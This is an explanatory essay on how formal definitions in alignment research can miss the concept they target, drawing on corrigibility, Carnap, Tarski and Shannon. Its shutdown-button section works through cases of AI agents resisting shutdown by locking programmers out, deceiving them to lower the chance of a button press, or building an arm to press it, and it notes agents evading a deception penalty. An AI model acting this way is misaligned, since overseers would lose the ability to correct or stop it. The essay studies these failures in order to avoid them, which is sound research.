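# Bad formalisations in conceptual alignment research: definitions that fit the words but not the concept

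## How a formal definition can fit the words and miss the concept

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the ends their makers intend. Some alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, but much of it is done on paper, because key words such as "goal", "agent", "deception" and "knowledge" have no settled meaning when applied to machines. Adam Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, called the work on paper conceptual alignment research and distinguished it from applied alignment research, which tests the resulting ideas by experiment. People who do conceptual work often try to formalise a loose concept, which means replacing it with a mathematical definition. Errors in this step are easy to overlook, because a definition can fit the English description of the concept and have correct theorems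 proved about it while still defining something else.

Agent foundations is the most mathematical branch of this work. Its name and first topics come from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda that Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Typical questions are what it means for part of the world to optimise something, and how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. John Wentworth grants in *Why Agent Foundations* that these sound like pseudo-philosophy to a newcomer. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* why the existing mathematics does not answer them. Standard models of rational action treat the agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game, acts through a fixed set of buttons and can hold the whole game in mind. A real agent is part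 of the world it acts on, and smaller than that world.

MIRI calls the aim of such work deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explains it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of wondering, at ten, what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation, a question that would have confused the best mathematicians of 1700 too. By twenty he was no longer confused, because Georg Cantor and others had developed concepts that a student could learn. Soares also points to Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in three lines. Faraday's intuitions were already mostly right, and Maxwell's equations put them in a form that other people could use.

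A second reason for wanting mathematics has more to do with safety. Wentworth looks for what he calls the "True Name" of a concept, a formulation that holds up under a great deal of optimisation pressure. A proof helps because it lists its assumptions, whereas a rule of thumb that has worked so far may depend on circumstances that nobody has noticed.

### From concept to sentence to formula to use

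A researcher starts with an intended concept, the idea she wants to capture, as shown by clear examples and the uses it must serve. She describes the concept in a sentence and turns the sentence into a formula. Then she or someone else applies the formula to a use-case, a concrete problem such as detecting whether a trained network pursues a goal. Part of the intended meaning can be lost at each of these steps.

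The sentence being formalised may omit a condition that readers who share the concept supply without noticing. The formula may follow the sentence word for word but use a logical symbol that behaves differently from the English word it replaces. And a formula that is a good account of the concept may still be useless for the problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is an example of this last failure. Demski and Garrabrant say it gives them a real understanding of an agent outside its environment, but AIXI is uncomputable, and the agents they worry about are inside their environments.

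How much a formal definition must do depends on its intended use, and agent-foundations researchers have different uses in mind. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts the published and informal arguments for the field. On the most modest view, the work only helps clarify topics that matter for safety. Others think alignment is hopeless unless we become less confused about agency, even if we never get an exact theory. On a stronger view, the field needs a theory precise enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up. On another, it needs a theory that roughly predicts what any agent will do, including one produced by opaque training. Rice and Manheim compare the last two to "there exists" and "for all". A definition of "goal" could be good enough for designing one agent but useless for inspecting someone else's. Critics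 doubt that even the weaker of these two theories is achievable. Rohin Shah expects theories of rationality to stay too imprecise to build on, and Daniel Dewey suspects that axiomatic descriptions would be too demanding to apply to any practical system.

### The shutdown button

Suppose programmers want to be able to switch off a powerful AI system, so they add a button and specify, "If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down." In elementary logic this is P → S, where P means the button is pressed and S means the agent shuts down. This conditional is false only when P is true and S is false, so if nobody ever presses the button, it is true whatever the agent does.

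Two bad agents therefore satisfy the definition. The first would ignore the button, but nobody happens to press it. The second would shut down if the button were pressed, but it has locked the programmers out of the room. The obvious repair is to read the "if" as a counterfactual (if someone were to press the button, the agent would shut down). This excludes the first agent, so the error there was in translating the English into logic. It doesn't exclude the second, because the English sentence itself contained nothing about access to the button, and no better translation would have fixed that.

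The counterfactual reading is also harder to formalise than it looks. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what follows from each choice. If it can prove that the five pays more, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. By Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, an agent that searches long enough will prove that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing. So it takes the five. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is then true because the agent does not take the ten, just as the button sentence is true of a button nobody can reach.

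Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what a fuller list of requirements would contain. A corrigible agent, in their usage, is one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. They model the agent as maximising a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The programmers have one function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, and they want to combine the two into a single function that meets at least these conditions:

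1. It gives the agent reason to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. It gives the agent reason to build other agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent does its normal work.

The button sentence covers only the first condition. The simplest combination uses the normal function if the button is not pressed and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if it is. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to prevent a press if the reward is too low and to cause one if it is too high.

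As an invented example, suppose normal work is worth 10, the chance of a button press is one half, and the agent can give up 1 of the work's value to deceive the programmers, which cuts that chance to one tenth. If shutdown is worth c, behaving normally has an expected value of 5 + 0.5c and deceiving has 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent does better by deceiving whenever c is below 7.75. If it can instead give up 1 to raise the chance of a press to nine tenths, it does better by doing so whenever c is above 10.25. The agent therefore has no reason to manipulate the button only when c is between 7.75 and 10.25, and if manipulation takes 0.1 from the work's value instead of 1, that range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. In every case the agent shuts down whenever someone presses the button, so the original sentence stays true even when the agent has reason to manipulate whether that happens.

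A natural next step is to make the agent indifferent to the button. Soares and colleagues write this as an equation, adapting a technique of their co-author Stuart Armstrong. They add a correction to the shutdown reward so that, for every action, the agent expects the same value given a press as given no press. They then prove that the agent will not sacrifice any of its normal work to change the chance of a press. This result falls short of the second and third conditions, although it resembles them. Suppose a coin is tossed and the agent gets 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The absence of a press would then guarantee heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10, and the correction would make a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the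 arm. It satisfies the equation but has a strong motive to meddle with the button, which "indifferent" was supposed to rule out.

The fourth condition fails outright. An agent writing control software for construction machinery would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines respond to a shutdown command, because the correction compensates the agent in advance for whatever it would lose in a shutdown.

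Even with a perfect combination, the formula would still have to be applied to a use-case. The model assumes a function that rewards shutting down, an assumption that Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. An agent halfway through putting up a building could release the heavy machinery at once, with people standing nearby, or it could first dismantle what it has begun, staying partly active for days. The symbol S covers both and doesn't specify which the agent should do.

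The list itself may also not be the right one. Soares and colleagues say that they do not yet know what corrigible behaviour entails. They find the fourth and fifth conditions in tension because it is unclear how much normal work an agent should give up to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, disputes how much the third condition matters. The paper proposes an AI that wants to be shut down, on the grounds that such a system would switch itself off rather than harm anyone if it escaped control. Goldstein discusses the objection that it would manipulate people into pressing the button, and judges the problem not so serious. A more precise definition would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what we need the concept to do.

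### Two kinds of pressure on a definition

A proxy is a quantity that agrees with the intended concept in familiar cases but can differ from it in others. Test scores are a proxy for education, and step counts are a proxy for health. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop matching the intended concept once someone or something optimises for the proxy.

Neth gives a simple example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Let x be the amount of happiness in the world, y the amount of beauty, and x + y the true value. Limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so a planner maximises x alone. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, with a true value of 6, the planner can first raise x to about 3.58 without reducing y, which also raises true value. After that, every gain in happiness requires reducing beauty. The planner ends at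 x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true value has dropped to about 4.25, although 6.64 was attainable. Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, the same policy leads to the same point, but there it raises true value slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Maximising a proxy is therefore not always harmful, and Neth's paper is largely about when it is.

As a reply in the discussion under *Why Agent Foundations* puts it, "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation." If a proxy never differs from the true value by more than some small amount ε, maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value. Serious losses require a region where the proxy is not even roughly right. So a definition's agreement with familiar examples is weak evidence that it fits the concept when those examples all resemble one another.

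An AI system can supply the optimisation. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This solution met the specification as written, and nothing in the procedure referred to what the specification was meant to achieve.

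A researcher choosing a definition isn't looking for a loophole. She has a few candidate formulas, one of which yields theorems while the others yield a page of special cases. She keeps the one that yields theorems, perhaps with no better justification than a few sensible properties that its rivals share, and then picks questions it can answer. Shimi has remarked that the finished mathematics also looks far more like serious research than the fuzzy intuition it was meant to capture. Institutions add to the pressure, because she can publish theorems but usually can't publish the worry that a definition has missed its concept. In Neth's example, a department that maximises publication count as a proxy for research success ends up flooding the journals with variations on the same paper.

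Bird and Layzell could find the radio by examining the board, but a badly chosen definition leaves no misbehaving device to examine, and the theorems proved from it are true.

Programmers might define "deception" and subtract a penalty from an agent's utility whenever the definition applies. According to Soares and colleagues, an agent that still has an incentive to mislead its programmers will then look for exotic ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the definition. The definition had this gap from the start, but the gap may have been harmless while the definition was only in a paper.

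### Why neither proof nor prediction is enough

Alex Altair (2025), a researcher in agent foundations, offers a reason why the standard ways of catching errors in mathematics and science do not suffice in his field. In his essay *Agent foundations*, he describes mathematics as deriving theorems from axioms that need not match the world, and science as looking for a simple theory that fits the observations and predicts new ones. He argues that agent foundations differs from both because it studies a real phenomenon, agents, using almost exclusively mathematical methods, while its practitioners are still unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

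Altair finds it hard even to think of an experiment that would help him. He writes that powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to create for a test, and that the models available to him did not show what he wanted to understand. His favourite comparison is the theory of computation, which people worked out largely by thinking, before computers existed.

One commenter on the essay argues that for every mathematical model that captures a complex system, vastly more look similar but fail, and only observation can show which are which. Since humans and current AI models are both available for study, the commenter sees little reason to trust a theory of agency that covers neither. The same commenter suspects that computation was luckily easy to formalise, and that nobody knows whether agency will be too. Readers also disputed Altair's claim that Alan Turing wanted to understand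 computation in order to build better computers. They replied that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted he was not very confident of his account.

His replies narrow the gap. By "experiments" he did not mean all contact with reality, and he says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world. He hopes for a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but says that after a little over three years he does not yet have one to test. That is a reasonable account of early work, but it means that, for now, the main check on his definitions is the judgement of the people who write them.

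The shutdown button shows that proof and prediction can each miss a mismatch between a definition and the intended concept. The theorem about indifference is correct, but it establishes only what follows from the equation. Soares and colleagues found the mismatch only when they tried a case with a coin. Testing predictions can fail in a similar way. In a laboratory where the agent cannot interfere with the button, the prediction "if the button is pressed, the agent shuts down" would pass every trial, even if the agent would interfere as soon as it could.

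One commenter under Wentworth's post suggests judging a definition by whether the concept it defines relates robustly to other concepts that are defined separately. Anyone can define force by how far a spring stretches, but that definition might not hold up elsewhere. People came to trust the modern concept of force largely because it relates robustly to mass and acceleration, which each have their own definition. For mathematical concepts such as probability, the commenter adds, the support usually comes from a proof that connects them, ideally with experimental evidence as well.

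## What philosophers require of a formal definition

The idea of judging a concept by its connections with other concepts predates alignment research. In the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the Vienna Circle philosopher Rudolf Carnap made such connections one of four requirements for explication, his name for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can be used in its place.

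### Carnap's four requirements

Explication starts without any mathematics. The person doing it says which concept she means, giving examples of uses she intends and of uses she does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* mentions the logician Alfred Tarski, who defined "true" as it occurs in "true sentence" and left "true friend" alone. Then she constructs the new concept. Carnap has four requirements for it, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

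1. It is similar to the old concept, so that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one.
2. It is exact, with rules of use that fit it into a system of scientific concepts.
3. It is fruitful, meaning that it helps people state many general truths (empirical laws, or theorems if the concept is a logical one).
4. It is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example of warmth shows how these requirements work together. People first judge warmth by how things feel, then learn to compare things as warmer or colder, and finally measure their temperature in degrees. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, but on a cold morning a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Physicists go by the thermometer because temperature, unlike the feeling of warmth, appears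 in laws such as the one relating a gas's pressure to its volume.

The departure is larger with fish. The everyday concept once included whales, and zoologists replaced it with one that excludes them, which Carnap calls Piscis. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) quotes his remark that the two concepts "do not even approximately coincide". Zoologists preferred Piscis because they could make more true generalisations about it. For example, "They all have gills" would be false if whales counted as fish.

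Carnap's method does not give a single correct replacement, because different purposes call for different ones. His work on confirmation illustrates this. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, there are two natural ways to put this in terms of probability. One is that H is probable given E, so P(H | E) exceeds some threshold. The other is that E makes H more probable than it was, so P(H | E) > P(H).

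Suppose a patient has a 99 per cent chance of being free of a rare disease, and a positive test lowers this to 90 per cent. If the threshold for confirmation is 80 per cent, the positive test confirms that the patient is healthy by the first definition and counts against it by the second. Carnap admitted in the preface to his second edition that he had failed to distinguish the two concepts in parts of the first edition. The same confusion explains a puzzle raised by Carl Hempel, who derived from several plausible assumptions that every hypothesis confirms every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some of those assumptions belong to one meaning of "confirms" and some to the other. Both formulas were exact, and the mistake was not asking which concept each was meant to define.

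### Strawson's objection and Carnap's reply

Peter Strawson, who thought philosophers should study ordinary language, objected in 1963 that to replace a concept is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is the source of many philosophical problems. When someone restates such a problem in more exact terms, they may find that vague or ambiguous words created it, and a clearer problem takes its place. He also denied that there is a sharp line between ordinary and constructed languages, since people made their languages more precise only gradually. He wrote that the new concepts can "serve the same purposes as the ordinary concepts that created the puzzles".

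Hempel's puzzle supports Carnap, because it went away once he separated the two meanings. But his reply depends on knowing what the old concept was for, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck think Carnap paid too little attention to that. The reply also works best for problems that are just confusion. The programmers with the shutdown button want to be able to turn off a machine, and they aren't confused about a word. If someone defines "obeys the button" so that an agent that has locked them out satisfies the definition, they still can't turn it off.

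### The paradox of adequate formalization

Even people who accept Carnap's method face a difficulty that Dutilh Novaes and Reck call the paradox of adequate formalization. A formal concept has to resemble the informal one closely enough to be about the same thing and serve the same purposes. But it is worth having only if people learn something from it that they did not get from the informal concept, and they may learn less the more closely the two resemble each other.

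Philosophers had already noticed a stricter version of this problem, the paradox of analysis. A correct analysis must be identical to the concept it analyses, but then it seems nobody can learn anything from it. Carnap avoids the paradox by asking for similarity instead of identity. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think similarity and fruitfulness are still in tension, and they reject a referee's suggestion that this is only a trade-off.

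A definition can match the informal concept case for case and still teach a great deal. Turing's definition of computability seems to cover exactly the functions that people can calculate by following a finite set of simple rules, and he used it to prove that no such method can solve some precisely stated problems. Dutilh Novaes and Reck allow for this, since the mismatch they have in mind concerns what people can find out with a concept and need not concern which cases it covers.

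Dutilh Novaes and Reck support the value of formulas with research on statistical prediction rules, which are simple formulas fitted to past data. The Goldberg Rule uses a personality questionnaire to classify psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic. It is right in 70 per cent of cases, while experts are right in 55 to 67 per cent. Another formula forecasts the price of mature Bordeaux from summer temperature, rain at harvest and rainfall in the previous winter, and it does better than forecasts based on the price of the young wine. Both formulas leave out most of what an expert would consider. They do not claim that these rules are explications. The wine formula and the wine expert answer the same question, and their answers can be checked against the eventual market price, but there is no comparable outcome for checking a formalisation of "agent".

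Each round of formalisation can also lose a little more of the concept. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace this in the history of logic. Debaters in Plato's Academy used many kinds of argument, including analogy and example. Aristotle's definition of a *syllogismos* kept only arguments whose conclusions follow by necessity. His formal system then kept only those with two premises and sentences of four forms, such as "All A is B". Logicians gained exactness at each stage, but a student who met only the final system could easily mistake it for a theory of argument in general.

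### Tarski's test

Tarski had a way of checking a definition that did not depend on waiting for results. In his work on truth in the 1930s he first stated a condition that any acceptable definition would have to meet, which he called a condition of material adequacy, and then built a definition to meet it. The condition is that the definition must imply, for each sentence of the language in question, a statement like this one:

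"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

People can accept such statements without having any theory of truth, but the condition still excludes some plausible definitions. Suppose someone defines a true sentence as one that all experts accept. Under this definition, "Snow is white" is true if and only if all experts accept it. The experts could be wrong, so the definition doesn't imply that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

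The condition also settles which sentences are true, given the facts. Under any definition that meets it, "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white, so any two such definitions agree about that sentence, and likewise about every other. Tarski departed from ordinary usage in one respect, by restricting his method to formal languages in which nobody can construct a sentence like "This sentence is not true". English allows that sentence, and applying the condition to it leads to a contradiction.

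Tarski's conditions for logical consequence, the relation between premises and what follows from them, were looser. True premises must necessarily give a true conclusion, and the argument must stay valid when its non-logical words are systematically replaced. John Etchemendy argued in 1990 that Tarski's definition does not capture the intuitive notion of consequence. But a critic of a definition also has to clarify the concept, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck complain that Etchemendy never said clearly what the intuitive notion was, which they say held back the debate that followed.

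Tarski's definitions unsurprisingly pass the tests he wrote for them. Dutilh Novaes and Reck do not object to this, because he had presumably put the core of each concept into the tests. The tests are still useful because a definition could have failed them, just as the indifference equation failed the conditions for corrigibility. But if the conditions are poorly chosen, a definition can meet them and still miss the concept.

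### Kreisel's squeezing argument

In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel argued that one can sometimes prove that a formal definition covers exactly the same cases as an informal concept. The philosopher Hartry Field later named this a squeezing argument. It works by placing the informal concept between two formal ones and then proving that the two formal concepts cover the same cases.

Kreisel's example was logical validity. *Squeezing arguments* (Smith 2010) gives a version for arguments in first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". Informally, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever things the world contains and however we interpret the names and predicates. This definition is vague because it does not specify what sorts of things, or how many, the world may contain.

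One of the two formal concepts is derivability, which means that the rules of a standard proof system lead from the premises to the conclusion. The other is having no counterexample in the natural numbers. A counterexample here is a way of reading the argument as being about 0, 1, 2 and so on that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every derivable argument is valid, because each rule of the proof system preserves validity and so does any chain of them.
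2. Every valid argument lacks a counterexample in the numbers. Consider "Everything is smaller than something, so there is something that everything is smaller than." Every number is smaller than some other number, but no number is larger than all of them. That is enough to make the argument invalid, whatever else validity may involve.
3. Every argument that lacks a counterexample in the numbers is derivable. This follows from the usual proof of Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem.

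So valid arguments have no counterexample in the numbers, arguments with no such counterexample are derivable, and derivable arguments are valid. All three concepts therefore cover the same arguments, and the vagueness about what the world might contain does not affect whether any first-order argument is valid.

Kreisel's own version concerns single sentences and uses every set-theoretic structure instead of the numbers. According to *From foundations to applications* (2026), he wanted to show that informal validity has a sharp boundary that leaves no first-order sentence unsettled.

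One can easily place a vague concept between two exact ones. In Smith's example, every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet. But many men are between five and seven feet, so no one can prove that the two exact concepts apply to the same men.

Kreisel's argument also needs two premises besides the theorem, and *From foundations to applications* points out that these are philosophical claims about what the informal concept contains. Smith adds that nobody could defend them for the everyday idea of validity. Everyday usage doesn't settle whether "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, or whether everything follows from a contradiction. Logicians had to make some choices before the argument could begin, so Smith rejects Field's claim that it is about the intuitive notion.

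*On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) quotes Stephen Read's observation that a logician who prefers non-classical rules can give the same kind of argument as Kreisel for those rules, provided they have a completeness theorem. Kreisel's argument therefore shows that a partly sharpened concept has an exact boundary, but it can't show that people sharpened the concept in the right direction.

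Dean and Kurokawa suggest that squeezing works where the principles people already accept about a concept, including those that link it to precise concepts, implicitly contain an exact definition. Smith believes that computability meets this condition once people agree that it means calculation by a finite symbolic procedure. That makes the theory of computation, Altair's favourite comparison, an unusually favourable case.

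Few concepts in alignment are ready for such an argument. For corrigibility, a researcher would need a precise property that guarantees it, a second precise property that every corrigible agent has, and a proof that any agent with one property has the other. The indifference equation cannot be the first property, because it does not even guarantee that an agent leaves the button alone. Shutting down after a press is too imprecise to be the second, as the example of the half-finished building showed. A uniqueness theorem, which proves that only one formula meets a list of conditions, would not establish that the list describes corrigibility.

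### Departures that serve the purpose and departures that defeat it

If a formal definition usually can't match the informal concept exactly, researchers need a way to tell which mismatches matter. The conditional in the shutdown example can be right or wrong depending on its use. Mathematicians can accept that P → S is true whenever P is false, because they use the conditional to get from P to S, and a case in which P is false can never lead them from a truth to a falsehood. With a shutdown button, a disobedient agent goes unnoticed in exactly those cases where P is false.

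A formal definition can depart from usage without harm if its intended use does not depend on the cases where the definition and the concept disagree. The departure serves the purpose if it also helps people state laws or prove results that they need, but it defeats the purpose if the intended use depends on those cases. For example, zoologists gain by excluding whales from fish, but an official who applied their definition to an old ban on catching fish in a bay would allow whaling there, even though "fish" included whales when the ban was written.

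A formal definition can be adequate even when it differs greatly from the concept. The standard first-order axioms of arithmetic are true of some strange number systems as well as the ordinary one, and they cannot prove some truths about ordinary numbers. Dutilh Novaes and Reck call these errors overgeneration (the definition covers too much) and undergeneration (it covers too little), and they say the axioms may still be adequate for purposes where they prove useful. So a counterexample, such as Edmund Gettier's to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, doesn't settle how much the mismatch matters for a particular use.

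Fruitfulness is a less reliable guide here than Carnap's examples suggest. Zoologists could connect their new concept to observed facts about animals. For a logical concept, Carnap mentions only theorems as a sign of fruitfulness, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck object that fruitfulness must involve more than deriving general statements. A researcher can prove many theorems from a definition of "agent" that excludes the machine she was worried about.

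## Proofs that single out one definition: the case of information

If having many theorems is weak support for a definition, a researcher might ask for a uniqueness theorem instead. John Wentworth argues for this in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* (2021). He calls a definition ad hoc if somebody chose it for a few sensible properties that many rival definitions also have. His example is the concept of information.

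### The colonel's complaint

Wentworth tells a story set in the early twentieth century, when people want to measure how much information one variable contains about another, such as how much a noisy thermometer reading tells them about an engine's temperature. The statistician Karl Pearson proposes the square of his correlation coefficient, ρ², which measures how closely the points on a scatterplot follow a sloping straight line. An engineer from Bell Telephone later has to build a secure system for the military, in which a signal Y that outsiders can see must contain no information about the secret message X. He designs the system so that the correlation between X and Y is zero. A few years later, a colonel reports that the enemy has been reading the messages. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs suggests using a different measure, mutual information, and the enemy can no longer read the messages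 so easily.

The story is a fable, so it isn't evidence that engineers make this mistake, or of how often they do. One reader asked for a historical reference and then warned against presenting thought experiments as history, giving the example of economists who tell a story about money emerging from barter and come to believe it. The mathematics in the fable is still sound, and a small example is enough to check it.

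Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the visible signal Y be X². The correlation is proportional to the average of XY minus the product of the averages of X and Y. Since X and XY = X³ both average zero, the correlation is 0. But an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and if she sees Y = 1, she knows that X is −1 or 1. Seeing Y therefore raises the chance that her best guess is right from one in three to two in three.

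According to Wentworth, Pearson's measure had three things in its favour besides being easy to calculate. It is zero when there is no information. When it equals one, one variable tells us everything about the other. It is also symmetric, so X tells us as much about Y as Y tells us about X. Other formulas also have these properties. One could instead take the squared correlation of e^X and e^Y, which in the example gives about 0.07 where Pearson's version gives 0. The three properties give no reason to prefer either number. The engineer had no reason to think that his own idea of "no information" matched Pearson's formula rather than one of its many alternatives.

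He could have patched the system by also requiring that X² be uncorrelated with Y, X with sin Y, and so on. Wentworth expects this to get complicated very quickly. A commenter added that requiring every function of X to be uncorrelated with every function of Y is equivalent to requiring zero mutual information. Both requirements mean that X and Y must be independent, so knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged.

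The fable doesn't quite justify Shannon's formula in particular. Keeping the messages secret requires independence, so any measure that is zero only for independent variables would have worked. An engineer could have used the largest squared correlation between any transformation of X and any transformation of Y, which is 1 in the example because X² matches Y perfectly. Shannon's formula is worth choosing when some leakage is unavoidable and people need to measure it.

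### Why only one formula is left

Shannon justified his formula in terms of sending messages. The mutual information between X and Y is how many fewer bits it takes, on average, to tell someone X if they already know Y.

In the example, telling a receiver which of three equally likely values X has takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.585. If the receiver knows Y, a third of the time she already knows X, and the rest of the time she needs one bit to tell −1 from 1, so she needs about 0.667 bits on average. Knowing Y therefore saves about 0.918 bits.

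Nobody can send a fraction of a bit, so the figure of 1.585 is an average over many values. Sending a single value of X with the codewords 0, 10 and 11 takes 1.667 bits on average, so knowing Y would save exactly 1 bit. Five values sent together have 243 possible combinations, which fit into 8 bits, or 1.6 bits per value. As the blocks get longer, the average approaches 1.585. The argument therefore singles out one formula only for someone who sends very long messages or is content to ignore the rounding. Wentworth allows for this when he says that the argument works "with a couple approximations". A commenter made a related point that, for noisy channels, mutual information gives the best possible rate over unlimited uses but is not very informative about a single use.

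Wentworth credits Adam Shimi with comparing the intuitive arguments for a definition to a set of equations, and the definition to a solution. Pearson's arguments are like equations with many solutions, of which he happened to pick one, while Shannon's are like equations with only one. So if people expect information to have some further property, such as protecting secrets when it is zero, either Shannon's formula has that property or their intuition is wrong. With Pearson's formula, their intuition could also be right but describe a different solution.

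A reader asked why there should be only one right measure. Wentworth replied that a set of equations can also describe a whole line or sphere, which is fine if that is what one meant. It is a problem when the equations describe a sphere, the intended concept is a circle, and the researcher slices the sphere with a plane she has no reason to choose. Similarly, he holds that if it is unclear whether some cases fall under a concept, the mathematics should leave those same cases fuzzy.

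This has little to do with rigour. Pearson's formula is as exact as Shannon's. Newton and Leibniz, on the other hand, based calculus on infinitely small quantities, which had no rigorous foundation until Abraham Robinson gave them one in the 1960s. Wentworth thinks these quantities were at first less ad hoc than the limits that replaced them, because they were closer to what people had in mind.

### Shannon's theorem of 1948

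Shannon also proved a uniqueness theorem in the strict sense. It concerns entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is about a single variable, and from which one can calculate mutual information as the uncertainty about X minus the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and H is to be the measure of uncertainty. Shannon set three conditions:

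1. H changes continuously with the probabilities.
2. When all n outcomes are equally likely, H increases with n.
3. If someone makes a choice in two stages, the total H is the H of the first stage plus the H of each possible second stage, weighted by the probability of reaching it.

He then proved that H must be −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where K is a positive constant that only fixes the unit. With logarithms to base 2 and K equal to 1, the unit is the bit.

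Shannon illustrated the third condition with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can also reach them by tossing a fair coin and then, if it lands tails, choosing between two options with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The direct calculation gives 1.459 bits. The coin gives 1 bit and the second choice gives 0.918, but the second choice happens only half the time, so the total is again 1 + 0.918/2 = 1.459 bits.

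The first two conditions, which sound the most obvious, exclude very little. They also allow a different measure of uncertainty, the chance that two independent draws give different outcomes, which is 1 − Σ pᵢ². It changes continuously, and with n equally likely outcomes it is 1 − 1/n, which increases with n. It fails the third condition, because it is 0.611 for Shannon's three outcomes but 0.722 when the two stages are added up in the way he requires. If the condition instead weighted the second stage by the square of the probability of reaching it, a quarter instead of a half, the total would be 0.611 and the measure would pass. Squaring makes sense for this measure because two draws can differ at the second stage only if both of them get there. Shannon's weighting is the natural one for counting bits, but someone who wants to know how often two randomly chosen animals belong to different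 species has a good reason to prefer the squared one.

Shannon wrote that neither the uniqueness theorem nor its assumptions were necessary for his theory. He said he gave the theorem mainly to make his later definitions more plausible, and that their real justification would lie in their implications. Those implications included results on how far one can compress a message and how fast one can send it. The definitions had support from both the theorem and these results, and it is hard to say how much confidence the theorem would deserve without them.

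### Information that nobody can use

Mutual information also fails to match what people mean in some cases, two of which appear in the discussion under Wentworth's essay. In the first, someone estimates a whole number between 1 and 10. Learning whether it is odd or even gives one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. The best guess has an average squared error of 8.25 before learning anything, 8 after learning whether the number is odd or even, and 2 after learning whether it is above 5. The commenter who raised this wanted a measure that gives partial credit for being close. He had settled on squared error but admitted that he could not justify it over the alternatives.

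Wentworth replied that the rough size of a thing usually affects more of the world. A wall's approximate height affects whether a tall person hits his head and whether the neighbour's lawn is in shadow, while hardly anything depends on whether the number of bricks is odd. On this view, mutual information would be the right measure if applied to enough other variables. Another commenter objected that people also care about some things more than others and can keep track of only a few.

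The second case is more damaging for a measure meant for secret messages. Suppose someone picks a random 128-bit number X and computes the hashes of X and X + 1 with a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, then deletes X. If the function gives a different output for each input, the first hash determines X, and X determines the second hash, so the two hashes share the maximum possible mutual information, about 128 bits. But an observer who has only the first hash would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ candidates to find the second. The commenter concluded that correlation gives false negatives and mutual information gives false positives, and advised researchers to track the direction in which a formalisation errs.

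The false positives matter a great deal in cryptography. Anyone can use a public key to encrypt a message, and the encrypted text and the public key together normally determine the message. An eavesdropper who has both therefore has complete information about the message in Shannon's sense, and the message is safe because she can't do the computation needed to recover it. Requiring zero mutual information between the message and what she sees would rule out public-key encryption.

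In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020) define a measure of information that accounts for the observer's limits. The definition starts with a family of predictors, which are the methods of assigning probabilities to Y that the observer can carry out. It compares the best predictor in the family without access to X to the best one with access to X, scoring each by the average number of bits needed to encode Y under its predictions. The usable information that X contains about Y for that observer is the reduction in bits from using X.

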